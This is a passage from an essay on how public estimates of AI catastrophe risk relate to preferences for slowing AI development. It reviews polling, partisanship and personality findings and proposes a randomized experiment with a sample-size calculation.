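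Some of this may be reasonable, since someone who trusts the people in charge should expect them to prevent more disasters. Anderson and Bishop also found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. For the European Union, the figures were 33% and 54%. If trust affects risk estimates in this way, party would change the estimate, and the estimate could then change the preferred pace of AI development.

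Party doesn't explain everything, though. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, the parties differed less on AI regulation than on the other issues. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a stronger preference for regulation that favors safety over innovation, while left-right ideology predicted little. These results are consistent with risk estimates coming before policy preferences, but they don't establish it, since people who want strict rules may also talk themselves into seeing more danger.

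Personality could matter as well. Guingrich and Graziano found that neurotic or lonely people tend to view AI's large-scale effects less favorably, according to PsyPost's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*.

Karpf points out that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement devoted to clearer reasoning that grew up around sites such as LessWrong. Members could pick up both a high p(doom) and a preference for slowing down AI development from friends and colleagues there. But people who are already worried also seek out the community because it takes their worry seriously.

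### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether people's risk estimates shape their support for rapid AI development or the reverse, researchers would have to change one and see whether the other follows. They could randomly assign people to read evidence about AI's dangers, a text about the diseases AI might cure, or something unrelated. Everyone would give a p(doom) and a preferred pace of development before reading, right afterward, and a month later.

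If the first group came to want slower development, that would suggest that estimates drive preferences, while a fall in the second group's p(doom) would suggest that attitudes drive estimates. Both could happen. The first result would be harder to interpret, because evidence of danger might also make people dislike AI, and that dislike could change their preferred pace. Researchers could check for this by asking people how they feel about AI.

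Researchers could use an existing measure of how fast people want AI to develop. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) averages people's agreement with three statements about slowing AI down, for example through government regulation.

No study seems to have combined a controlled comparison with measures of both p(doom) and preferred pace of AI development. Field assigned the texts at random, but none of the nine statements measured p(doom) or preferred pace. AI Impacts used a control argument and measured p(doom), but not preferred pace. Kestin and Soares had no control group and didn't ask about pace either. Finucane and colleagues used the right method, but they studied nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives rather than AI.

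One practical obstacle is that arguments change people's estimates so little. Suppose p(doom) has a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.4 with preferred pace, and that this correlation exists entirely because the estimate affects the preference. An argument that raises p(doom) by 1.3 points, as in the AI Impacts poll, would then shift preferred pace by only about 0.02 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 36,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift from answers given after the reading. With an effect as large as the one at Harvard, they would need only about 1,500 per group, but everyone in one group would have to spend an hour on material about human extinction.
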